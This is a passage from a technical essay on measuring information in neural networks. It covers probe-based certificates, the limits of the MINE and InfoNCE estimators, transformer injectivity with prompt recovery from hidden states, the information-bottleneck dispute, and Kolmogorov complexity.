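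### A certificate for part of a bit

Suppose a feature takes two values equally often, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. A researcher trains a probe, freezes it, and runs it on 10,000 independent held-out examples. Its average log loss is 0.30 bits. Subtracting this from H(Z) gives 0.70 bits, but 0.30 is only a sample average, and the true cross-entropy may be higher.

If the probe could assign a probability of zero to something that then happened, a single example could have an infinite penalty, and no finite sample could rule out such examples. The researcher therefore clips the probabilities, raising anything below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering anything above 0.99 to 0.99. Every penalty now lies between −log₂ 0.99 = 0.01 bits and −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits, a range of 6.63. (The 0.30 is the average after clipping.)

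Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, then limits how far the sample average can mislead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average exceeds the sample average by no more than

range × √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ) = 6.63 × √( 3.00 / 20,000 ) = 0.08 bits

where δ is 0.05. The true cross-entropy is therefore at most 0.38 bits, and the state carries at least 0.62 bits about the feature, with 95% confidence. McAllester and Stratos state a two-sided version, which would subtract 0.09 bits. With 1,000 examples, the one-sided subtraction would be 0.26 bits and the certificate would fall to 0.44. With 100 it would be 0.81 bits, and nothing would be left to certify.

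This is a real guarantee, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the activations or about how the network works. It does rest on conditions that are easy to break in practice:

- The examples must be independent draws from the population in question. Ten thousand words taken from 500 articles are not, because words in one article share an author and a topic.
- The researcher must fix the probe before looking at the held-out examples. If they try 50 probes and report whichever does best on those examples, the formula needs ln(50/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which subtracts 0.12 bits and leaves 0.58.
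- The entropy must be known. Balancing the two values by hand achieves this, but the certificate then applies to the balanced population and not to natural text. For a feature present in 5% of cases, the whole entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the same subtraction of 0.08 is a much larger share.

The certificate also inherits everything that was said about distributions. The grass detector would easily earn one for cows on the farm photographs.

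### Why a failed probe certifies nothing

A probe that does no better than guessing may be too weak to extract the information. The missing information would then be included in the average divergence term of the equation behind the probe bound, and we can't tell from the probe's score how large that term is.

No statistical method can close this gap in general. Suppose a state consists of 64 binary activations, with all 2⁶⁴ patterns equally likely. In the first case, the feature is a fair coin toss made afresh for each example. In the second, a single coin toss made in advance fixes the feature for each pattern. The mutual information between state and feature is 0 in the first case and 1 bit in the second. Among 10,000 examples, the chance that any pattern occurs twice is about 3 in a trillion. Without a repeat, the labels are independent fair coin tosses in both cases, so no analysis of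 the sample can distinguish them. A method that guarantees an upper bound for every distribution would therefore have to allow for the full bit every time.

McAllester and Stratos make a similar point about entropy. They argue that nobody can rule out a "superintelligent" model that would predict much better than current ones, and showing that the entropy is high would require proving that no such model exists.

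Upper bounds are possible if we know more. If the state takes only a few values, each of them recurs often enough to count. And if the network adds noise of a known kind to its state, so that p(s|x) is known for each input x, then for any distribution q(s)

I(X;S) ≤ average over x of KL( p(s|x) ‖ q(s) )

Poole and colleagues use this bound. A state can't share more information with a property of the input than it shares with the input itself, so if this bound is small, the state also has little information about the property. However, most trained networks add no such noise, and a researcher who inserts it is studying a different network. Another option is to estimate only the information that a fixed class of probes could extract. This estimate has guarantees in both directions, but it measures a different quantity from mutual information.

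### MINE and InfoNCE

The probe bound is hard to use when the variable to predict is an entire image or passage of text, because the variable's entropy is unknown and a probe would have to assign a probability to every possible value. Other lower bounds use a *critic*, a neural network that takes an input x and a state s and returns a score f(x,s). The critic only has to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones.

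MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the critic to maximise

average of f over real pairs − ln( average of e^f over shuffled pairs )

With exact averages, this is a lower bound on I(X;S) in nats for any critic, and it equals I(X;S) when f is the pointwise mutual information. It is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound when the averages are estimated from samples. Suppose a critic scores one shuffled pair in a million at 20 and the rest at 0. The true average of e^f is about 486, with a logarithm of 6.19. But 99% of the time, a sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs contains no high-scoring pairs, so the estimated logarithm is 0 and the final figure is too high by 6.19 nats, or 8.9 bits. For this reason, Poole and colleagues describe MINE's estimates as neither an upper nor a lower bound.

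InfoNCE, from van den Oord and colleagues (2018), is much more stable. It takes a batch of N real pairs and asks the critic, for each state, to pick out the right input from the N in the batch. Write πᵢ for the probability that the critic gives to the right one:

πᵢ = e^f(xᵢ,sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^f(xⱼ,sᵢ)

The InfoNCE estimate is log₂ N plus the average of log₂ πᵢ, where N is the batch size and πᵢ is the probability the critic assigns to the right input for sample i. Since no probability exceeds 1, the average is never positive and the estimate can't exceed log₂ N. With a batch of 128, the maximum is 7 bits. A critic that always assigns probability 1 to the right input therefore gives an estimate of 7 bits, even if the true value is 700 bits.

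InfoNCE underestimates mutual information even when the true value is within the ceiling, which is log₂ of the batch size. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025), Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues derived a tighter limit. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE gives at most 1.19 bits with a batch of 4, where the ceiling is 2 bits, and at most 1.93 bits with a batch of 64. They conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information, which seems too harsh when the values are small and only a lower bound is needed. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), which applies InfoNCE to problems in physics, points out that the ceiling is not a concern there because the quantities are at most a few bits.

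### The logarithmic ceiling

McAllester and Stratos proved that a ceiling of this kind applies to every method that guarantees, with high confidence, a lower bound on mutual information for any distribution. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number that, for every possible distribution, is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. If N is at least 50, that number is also at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96, whatever distribution the samples come from.

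A deck of cards illustrates the idea of the proof. Someone draws 1,000 cards, replacing each one and reshuffling, and never sees the same card twice. The deck might contain 10³⁰ different cards, in which case the entropy of a draw is about 100 bits. But a deck of ten million different cards would also produce no repeats about 95% of the time, and its entropy is only 23 bits. A procedure that returns "at least 50 bits" whenever there are no repeats would be wrong about the smaller deck about 95% of the time. A procedure that is reliable for every deck must therefore return a low bound for the large deck too.

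For any distribution, McAllester and Stratos construct a second one with limited entropy. They keep the most probable values, a constant multiple of N² of them, and replace the rest with the same number of equally likely values. The new distribution has entropy of at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. Values from the altered part very rarely occur twice in N samples, so the pattern of repeats looks the same as before. A reliable lower bound on entropy must therefore hold for both distributions, which limits it to the entropy of the new one. Since the mutual information of discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy and has the same limit. The result for continuous variables follows by binning.

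With 10,000 examples the ceiling is 34 bits, and with a million it is 47. Certifying that a state shares 1,000 bits with the image that produced it would take more than 10¹⁴⁹ examples. This rules out any distribution-free certificate that a layer retains most of the information in a large input. The ceiling also contradicts a theorem in the paper that introduced MINE, according to which a moderate number of samples is enough. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to a misapplied inequality in the proof.

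The ceiling does not affect small values. Even with 50 examples it is 18 bits, while a feature with 40 equally likely values, roughly the number of tags in a detailed part-of-speech scheme, has an entropy of 5.3 bits. For a binary feature, ordinary sampling error limits the certificate, and that error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The ceiling does matter when training networks by maximising these bounds. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) observes that the information shared by successive frames of a video grows with the number of objects in the scene. A network can pick the right next frame from a random batch by tracking a few of those objects, so representing the others does little to improve the training objective.

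McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that gives up the guarantee. They fit one model that predicts X alone and another that predicts X from Y, then subtract the second cross-entropy from the first. Each cross-entropy is too high by an unknown amount, so the difference may be too high or too low. They tested the estimator on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables that shared 106.29 nats, with batches of 128. It gave 104.18 nats, while MINE gave 34.56 and InfoNCE gave 4.85, which is ln 128. They had tuned every estimator's settings to come as close as possible to the known answer, which is impossible with real data. On real text, their estimator gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and about −2 bits for shuffled pairs, close to the true value of zero for shuffled pairs. Certifying 120 bits without assumptions would take about 10¹⁷ pairs.

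### Tests against known answers

Few datasets have a known true value, because mutual information has a closed formula for only a few distributions. Researchers can create more by starting with a simple pair of variables whose mutual information is known and applying an injective function to each, which makes the data more complicated but leaves the mutual information unchanged. They can also pair photographs by class. If two images share nothing except the digit they show, the ten digits are equally common, and the digit is always recognisable, the images share log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats.

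*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several families of estimator on synthetic data and on images. One estimator, MINDE, trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove noise from one variable both with and without the other as input. On synthetic data with one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods, which need little computation, beat critics such as MINE and InfoNCE, especially when the true mutual information was high. On images, the results depended heavily on how the researchers presented the data. The table gives the errors, in nats, for pairs from the same class when the true value was 2.3. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

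| Data | KSG | MINE | InfoNCE | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 raw pixels | too slow | 0.40 | too slow | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 numbers from a trained network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 512 numbers from a trained network | too slow | 0.02 | 0.03 | numerical failure |

The critics failed completely on the raw CIFAR-10 pixels. The good results in the lower rows are encouraging for work on internal states, since they come from inside a network trained to recognise images. But that network had already made the class easy to read, and mutual information might be much harder to estimate for a feature that the network was not trained to separate.

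An estimate of mutual information can depend strongly on how the variables are encoded, even though the true value doesn't change under invertible transformations. Foresti and colleagues tested MINDE on Gaussian variables with 64 dimensions on each side and 100,000 training examples, and it recovered about 100 of 128 nats. When they passed each coordinate through an invertible function that made its values evenly spread, the true value was still 128 nats, but the estimate was about 50. They also point out that high values are sensitive to small errors even for two scalar Gaussian variables. A correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 6.56 nats, so an error of one part in a million in the correlation can change the answer substantially.

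In its developers' own tests, *InfoBridge* (2025), which also uses diffusion-like processes, came closest to the high true values, while MINE and InfoNCE missed them. The tests used 20 to 160 dimensions, true values from 10 to 80 and 100,000 training examples. This result doesn't conflict with the logarithmic ceiling, because accuracy on a few smooth test distributions doesn't guarantee accuracy on all distributions.

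Abdelaleem and colleagues studied what makes estimation feasible with few examples. They took ten pairs of correlated variables that shared 4 bits in total and passed each side through a fixed random network that output 500 numbers. InfoNCE, with the safeguards they propose, recovered the 4 bits almost exactly from 256 examples. When they raised the true value to 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7, the ceiling for its batch size of 128. On pairs of distorted and noisy MNIST digits, the estimate from 16,384 examples was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3.

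Then they spread the same 4 bits over 100 pairs of variables instead of ten, so each pair contributed only 0.04 bits. Even with about 100,000 examples, the estimate recovered only part of the total, and with 500 pairs it stayed far below the true value. The number of dimensions that carry the dependence seems to matter much more than the number of activations. Estimation is well suited to a feature that a layer encodes along a few directions, but it can easily miss information spread thinly over hundreds of directions.

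A researcher with a real network doesn't know which of these situations applies. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend splitting the data into equal parts, with the number of parts ranging from one to ten, estimating the mutual information in each part, and plotting the estimates against the number of parts. If the points lie close to a straight line, the researcher can extend the line to estimate the value that unlimited data would give. If they curve, the researcher should report that the estimate failed. Abdelaleem and colleagues concede that the estimate can be wrong even when the line is straight, if the critic is too limited to detect the dependence.

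## Why nearly every internal state carries the information

A whole layer of a language model is too large for reliable estimates of its mutual information with the input, but a proof makes estimation unnecessary for the most common type of model. The proof shows that, in exact arithmetic, the layer's state almost always carries as much information about any feature as the input text does, even if the network is untrained.

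### The data-processing inequality

The proof starts from a theorem called the data-processing inequality: computing on a variable cannot raise its mutual information with anything else. Let Z be a feature, S a state, and T the result of a computation on S, possibly with some random noise of its own. The information that S and T jointly carry about Z splits in two ways:

I(Z;S,T) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;T|S)

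I(Z;S,T) = I(Z;T) + I(Z;S|T)

Someone who already knows S learns nothing more about Z from T, so I(Z;T|S) is 0. The term I(Z;S|T) is an average of mutual informations, so it cannot be negative. Therefore

I(Z;S) = I(Z;T) + I(Z;S|T) ≥ I(Z;T)

If a memory records which of eight places an object is in, it carries 3 bits. A later register that keeps only "left half" or "right half" carries 1 bit, and nothing computed from that register alone can restore the other 2 bits.

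If the computation is injective, S is also a function of T, so the inequality holds in the other direction too, and I(Z;S) = I(Z;T). The proof doesn't depend on what Z is, so an injective map preserves mutual information with every feature. For example, encryption with a fixed key is injective, so even an unreadable ciphertext carries as much information about every feature as the plaintext does.

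### BERT and the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this result to BERT, a language model from Google. BERT turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence, called a contextual embedding. The word "love" gets one embedding in "love is blind", where it is the subject, and another in "greed can blind love", where it is the object. Their argument has four steps:

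1. BERT computes its embeddings from the sentence alone, so they cannot carry more information about a grammatical label than the sentence does.
2. No two contextual embeddings are the same.
3. The sentence is therefore a function of the embeddings, so it cannot carry more information about the label than they do.
4. The embeddings and the sentence carry exactly the same amount.

The second step is an assumption, which Pimentel and colleagues defend by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many lists of real numbers, so two sentences would be infinitely unlikely to share an embedding. This shows that every sentence could have its own embedding, but not that BERT gives it one. A network with all its weights set to zero also outputs lists of real numbers, but it gives every sentence the same list.

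If the assumption holds, probing BERT for syntax with a perfect probe measures a property of the language. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion about their own method, which compares BERT with a *control*, an embedding that depends only on the word itself. With perfect probes, BERT's advantage over the control is the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the label, and any other model with unique embeddings would have the same advantage.

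They ran the comparison anyway, on eleven languages including Basque, Korean, Tamil and English. One control was fastText, a set of word vectors learned from large amounts of text. The other was "one-hot", which gives each word its own arbitrary code. The table shows some of their estimates, in bits, of the uncertainty left after a probe has read each embedding. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.

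| Label and language | Entropy of label | After BERT | After fastText | After one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Dependency, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Dependency, Tamil | 3.78 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 2.44 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages for parts of speech. It beat fastText in all eleven for dependency labels, but its largest gain, in English, was 0.55 bits, or 12% of the label's entropy. Its gain over the one-hot control reached 34% in Tamil.

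Some of these numbers cannot be differences in mutual information. If BERT's embeddings are unique, they determine the word and therefore its fastText vector, so they must carry at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText does. Yet the estimate for BERT in Turkish is lower. Similarly, if fastText gives different words different vectors, both controls identify the word and nothing else, so they carry the same information about any label. But their estimates differ by 0.35 bits for English dependency labels and by 1.21 bits for Tamil, where the probes had only about 6,000 training examples. The gap reflects how easily a probe can learn from each control's vectors with limited data.

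Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the strongest probe available, although simple probes were commonly preferred. They trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best. But if their theorem is right, a better probe brings the estimate closer to a number that doesn't depend on BERT at all. They ended by recommending that the field study *ease of extraction* instead.

### Why transformers keep prompts apart

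*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) replaced the assumption of uniqueness with a theorem about decoder-only transformers. These models, which include GPT-2 and Llama, read text from left to right in tokens (words or parts of words), so only the state at the last token depends on the whole prompt. The theorem is that if the initial weights are random, then with probability one any two different prompts give different last-token states, both before training and after any fixed number of training steps. It doesn't strictly cover BERT, which reads in both directions.

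The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the network's weights. If every component of the network is *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, then the squared distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For instance, if a network had a single weight w and two prompts gave the states w² and 3w, the states would coincide only at w = 0 and w = 3. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling either value.

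We still need to show that the distance isn't zero for every choice of weights, and one choice that separates the two prompts is enough. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that reduce the last state to that token's embedding and position. If they differ only earlier, an attention head, which copies information between positions, can carry some information about the first mismatch to the last position. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so the set of weights that fail to separate at least one pair still has zero volume.

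If the weights have a continuous distribution before a step of gradient descent, they still have one afterwards, so training has zero probability of pushing them onto this bad set. This holds because the step is a real-analytic map that, outside a set of no volume, doesn't collapse the space of weights into fewer dimensions.

The theorem holds even though parts of a transformer give different inputs the same output. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) come out the same. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that language models are invertible on a restricted set of inputs, though not on arbitrary ones. Real prompts produce a finite set of points in a continuous space, and the theorem guarantees only that no two of those points coincide.

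The proof's other assumptions matter more in practice. It needs exact real numbers and smooth activation functions, and it fails if two tokens share an embedding. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the training result to other smooth optimisers but excluded gradient clipping and low-precision updates. Both are common, so for most large models the evidence that training preserves injectivity is partly empirical.

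### Collision searches and recovered prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from web pages, encyclopedia articles and computer code through six language models and compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

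With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, so a search can cover only a tiny fraction of them. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) found no identical pairs among sampled embeddings of DNA sequences, but notes that such an audit does not establish injectivity. The searches do show that frequent collisions among ordinary texts are very unlikely.

Injectivity means that the prompt is recoverable in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts in practice, with an algorithm, SipIt, that uses the states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then keeps that token and moves to the second position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. SipIt exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small,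 taking 28 seconds on average. Recovering prompts efficiently from the state at the last position alone is still an open problem.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, approached the same problem with a different search through GPT-2's embedding space. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with one setting and 97.5% when they allowed more steps and more candidate tokens. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. SipIt recovered every prompt in their comparison, so the hidden states contained the information even when the other search failed to recover it.

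### Trained and untrained networks

Since the theorem covers networks with random weights, total mutual information cannot be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Suppose that half of a set of prompts make a true claim and half a false one, and that the wording determines which. The last-token state then carries 1 bit about truth in both a trained network and one with random weights. In both networks, it also carries all the information about whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime.

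Von Strauss proved the result separately for each layer, so a plot of true mutual information against depth would normally be flat too. He also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked the distances between its internal states for different prompts, relative to the overall size of those states. These relative distances showed no systematic drift during training.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from internal states to a model's next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about exact arithmetic. By this measure, the full list of probabilities also carries all the information in the prompt, including details irrelevant to the next token.

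Nikolaou and colleagues regard injectivity as good for probing because it means a probe never fails for lack of information. This is true for whole states and for features that the prompt determines. But injectivity also makes a probe's success less informative. If the information had to be there, a high score is evidence only about its form, and we need to compare it with the same probe's score on an untrained network or on the raw text.

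### The information-bottleneck dispute

A similar problem had already come up in research on whether networks discard information as they learn. The *information bottleneck* is the idea that a good internal state keeps the information in its input about the correct answer and discards the rest. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns. They reported that the layers first gained information about both the input and the answer, then, over a much longer period, lost information about the input. They called this loss compression and linked it to good performance on new data.

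Their networks were deterministic, which makes the result puzzling. If the inputs are discrete and no two produce the same state, I(X;S) equals the entropy of the input, so it can't change during training. If the input is continuous, I(X;S) is usually infinite. For example, if the input can be any number between 0 and 1 and the activation is twice the input, reading the activation to ten binary places gives about ten bits about the input, and reading it to a thousand gives about a thousand. The state's mutual information with a discrete feature stays finite, since it can't exceed the feature's entropy.

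The apparent compression came from the bins. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each activation's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 intervals. For example, suppose a single neuron computes tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and 1, and x takes 4,096 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. Different inputs always give different outputs, so the true mutual information between input and output is 12 bits for every positive weight w. The binned estimate is 1.9 bits at w = 0.1, 4.5 at w = 1 and 2.3 at w = 10. As the weight grows, the outputs first spread over more bins and then crowd into the two at the ends, so the estimate rises and then falls as if the neuron had learned and then compressed.

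Saxe and colleagues argued in 2018 that this kind of saturation explained the compression phase. They found that networks with ReLU activations, which don't flatten out at the top, generally showed no such phase and could still perform well on new data. In 2019, Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the true mutual information in deterministic networks like these is constant or infinite, and that binned estimates instead track how tightly the states cluster. They proposed adding noise to the network itself, which makes the mutual information finite and able to change. In some of these noisy networks, they observed compression as inputs of the same class moved closer together.

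The mathematical objection still stands, and the original study's curves are best read as a record of clustering at one bin width. The idea of distinct training phases is still in use, however. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), from a doctoral course in Bolzano, reproduces the curves. It also describes three phases of training using the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients, which can be calculated without estimating mutual information.

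### Rocks, computer cases and cameras

Flint's objections to equating knowledge with mutual information raise the same difficulty for physical objects. The computer's case and the orbiting rock both pick up information from the light that strikes them. Flint also gave the example of self-knowledge. An object's mutual information with itself is already at its maximum, because I(S;S) = H(S), so a computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope gains no knowledge by this measure.

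Mutual information handles the self-knowledge case fairly well. The observer can repeat the scan with different wiring layouts and measure the mutual information between the computer's memory and its wiring. If there are eight equally likely layouts and the memory starts out independent of them, the mutual information rises from 0 to 3 bits during the scan.

The other cases are harder to dismiss. A reader posting as duck_master replied that knowledge is mutual information, at whatever level of detail the observer considers. A physicist who could examine every particle of the rock would learn about human affairs, so on this view the rock knows about them when considered as a collection of particles, but not when considered as an ordinary solid object. Another reader asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. The answer was that an object lacks knowledge of a fact if it has no relationship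 to that fact. This view is consistent, but it wouldn't help the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner, because any vacuum cleaner with a camera has information about its owner's psychology, and so would a network with random weights connected to the same camera.

*Coarser measurement* is a more practical reply. It ignores microscopic marks on the rock and the case but still registers the computer's memory cells. Flint tried a version that counts only states like the zeros and ones of a digital computer, whose next values an observer can predict without knowing the underlying physics. A video recorder still passes this test. By the data-processing inequality, it has at least as much information about the people it films as any model computed from the footage, although the model would worry Flint far more.

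Coarse measurement does not exclude much in neural networks either. Von Strauss rounded activations to 8 bits and found that no two of his sampled prompts produced the same rounded activations. Coarse measurement can also exclude too much. If two inputs give activations of 0.500001 and 0.500002, and the next layer subtracts 0.5 and multiplies by a million, coarse measurement misses a difference that may affect the network's output.

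*Added noise* has a similar drawback. Suppose a binary feature, present half the time, moves an activation up or down by 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the activation carries almost the full bit. With a standard deviation of 1 it carries 0.49 bits, and with 10 it carries 0.007. Multiplying the activation by ten before adding the noise would change all these values, even if the next layer divides by ten. Adding noise therefore makes the measure depend on the code, although mutual information was attractive because it did not.

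One might set the noise level by adding as much noise as the network can tolerate. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested something close to this as a way to protect users' prompts. An attacker saw a noisy last-token state from the middle of a model and had to pick out the right prompt from a large set of candidates. Bell tried 1,536 kinds and levels of Gaussian noise, and none combined moderate privacy with moderately accurate predictions when the attacker knew how the noise was distributed. One scheme held the attacker's success to 0.1% or less but made the predictions much worse. Other kinds of noise or other architectures might do better, but noise mild enough for these models to keep working seems to leave most prompts identifiable.

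Finite precision removes the infinities, because a computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits. It also means that injectivity must fail for some inputs. A state of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. There are more than 2⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 4,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, so some of them must share a last-token state. However, nearly all sequences of that length are gibberish. A 20-token prompt from the same vocabulary needs at most 340 bits, far fewer than the 65,536 bits in the state.

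Later in the exchange, duck_master suggested to Flint that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough for an agent to act on. Flint answered that notches on a piece of wood recording the moon's path are a very simple representation, but do not give the same power to act as a textbook on Newtonian mechanics.

### Where the measure still discriminates

Total mutual information is a poor test of what a large state represents, because a large state can carry information about every feature at once, but it is more useful for a small state, which can't. If several features are independent of one another, the information that a state carries about each of them adds up to no more than the state's entropy. One binary activation can carry at most 1 bit, so across ten independent binary features it averages at most 0.1 bits each. If it carries 0.9 bits about one of them, such as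 whether a photograph contains a cow, it can carry at most 0.1 bits about the other nine combined. An untrained network is unlikely to contain such an activation by chance, so finding one in a trained network is evidence about what training did.

A state with few dimensions can still distinguish every input if its resolution is high enough. Projecting a finite set of distinct points onto a randomly chosen line keeps them all distinct with probability one, so in exact arithmetic a single number can identify every prompt in a finite set. A stored 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 values, so it can't distinguish more prompts than that. A ReLU neuron merges inputs even in exact arithmetic, because it outputs 0 for everything below its threshold.

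Even a subspace of moderate size can hold a lot of information. Bell measured how much of the distance between the most similar prompts lay within the 128 directions in which a change to the state most affects the model's loss. Across ten models, the share was close to what 128 random directions would capture, which is about 18% in a state of 4,096 dimensions. At 16 bits per direction, such a subspace can hold 2,048 bits, six times the number needed to specify a 20-token prompt.

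Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits, has to be severe before it gives different prompts the same state. When von Strauss rounded activations to 4 bits, a small number of prompts collided, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights changes the network without rounding its states. A few collisions remove very little information. If 100 separate pairs collide among 100,000 equally likely prompts, the state loses 0.002 bits of its 16.6 bits of information about the prompt.

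Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is therefore most likely to reveal something when the parts compared are very small, such as single neurons rounded to a few levels by the same rule in both networks. Searching every direction in a layer for the one that best separates cows from other pictures is training a linear probe, and the result no longer describes the network alone.

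## Information between two individual objects: Kolmogorov complexity

Every measure so far has needed a distribution over features and states, which a single chart or a single trained network doesn't supply. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the information in one object by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote Kolmogorov's reasons. He thought probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he could not see how to apply them to a novel, or to the information in a translation relative to the original. He also remarked that a map gives a good deal of information about a region, although the microstructure of its paper and ink is unrelated to that of the land. A measure that worked for one map and one region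 would be close to what Flint was looking for.

### The shortest program that prints a string

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The string can be any finite record, such as a photograph file or a list of weights. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Only the loop's count depends on the string's length, and the number 10,000 takes 14 bits. The first million bits of π look random, but a short program prints them too.

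Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the strings of length n can have a complexity below n − k. If someone records a million fair coin tosses, the chance that the record's complexity is more than 20 bits below its length is less than one in a million.

The *conditional complexity* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is a photograph and x is its negative, K(x) may be millions of bits, but K(x|y) is only the length of a program that flips every bit.

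*Algorithmic mutual information* is the saving from printing two strings with one program instead of two. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, writes it as

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. Shannon's mutual information has the same form, with entropies in place of complexities. For the photograph and its negative, one program prints both at almost the cost of one, so they share nearly all their information.

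The difference K(x) − K(x|y) is almost the same quantity, and *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) uses a definition of this form. The two differ slightly because knowing a string isn't enough to know its complexity. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi note in *Algorithmic Statistics* that for some strings y of length n, someone who has y still needs nearly log₂ n more bits to specify K(y). That is about 20 bits for a string of a million bits, which is negligible only for long strings.

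### Changing the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose a 50,000-bit compiler written in language A translates programs from language B. A program in A can print x by running this compiler on the shortest B program for x, so K in language A is at most 50,000 bits more than K in language B, whatever x is. A compiler in the other direction gives the opposite bound. So for any two general-purpose languages, the complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string, a result called the *invariance theorem*.

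The constant hardly matters for a string of a trillion bits, but for a short string it can be larger than everything else. For this reason, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, consider the complexity of one particular string not very meaningful as a number. According to *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), which applies the theory to cellular automata, the constant may depend on the machine, the chosen encodings and any functions held fixed in the argument. Algorithmic mutual information has the same problem, since each of its three terms can shift.

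### Thompson's proposal

Chloe Thompson, replying to Flint's essay, suggested using conditional complexity to define knowledge. If x is the value of a feature, such as an object's location, and r is the state of a region, such as a sheet of paper, then the region contains

K(x) − K(x|r)

bits of knowledge about x. The aim was to capture how usable information is. Thompson thought that a map locked in a safe still contains knowledge, but that sensor readings from a go-kart driven round an area should count for less than a map of it, because answering a question from the readings takes a longer algorithm.

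Under this definition, a dot placed at random on a map contains knowledge if it happens to match the object's position. Thompson considered this an advantage because we could ask whether an inscription on a rock from space contained knowledge without knowing what had produced it.

Two objects are very unlikely to share a lot of information by coincidence. Grünwald and Vitányi show that randomly processing a string has a probability of at most about 2⁻ᵈ of raising its algorithmic mutual information with another given string by d bits. A random dot on a map with 64 squares has a 1 in 64 chance, or 2⁻⁶, of being in the right square, and a correct dot provides about 6 bits of information. If the scratches on a rock gave the right squares for 170 objects placed at random, the rock would share about 1,020 bits with the arrangement, and the probability of this happening by accident would be about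 2⁻¹⁰²⁰. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a related result, called "no information ex nihilo", that no procedure, deterministic or randomised, can reliably create a string that has high mutual information with a given one. A large value is therefore strong evidence of some connection, but it doesn't show the direction, since someone may have arranged the objects to match the rock.

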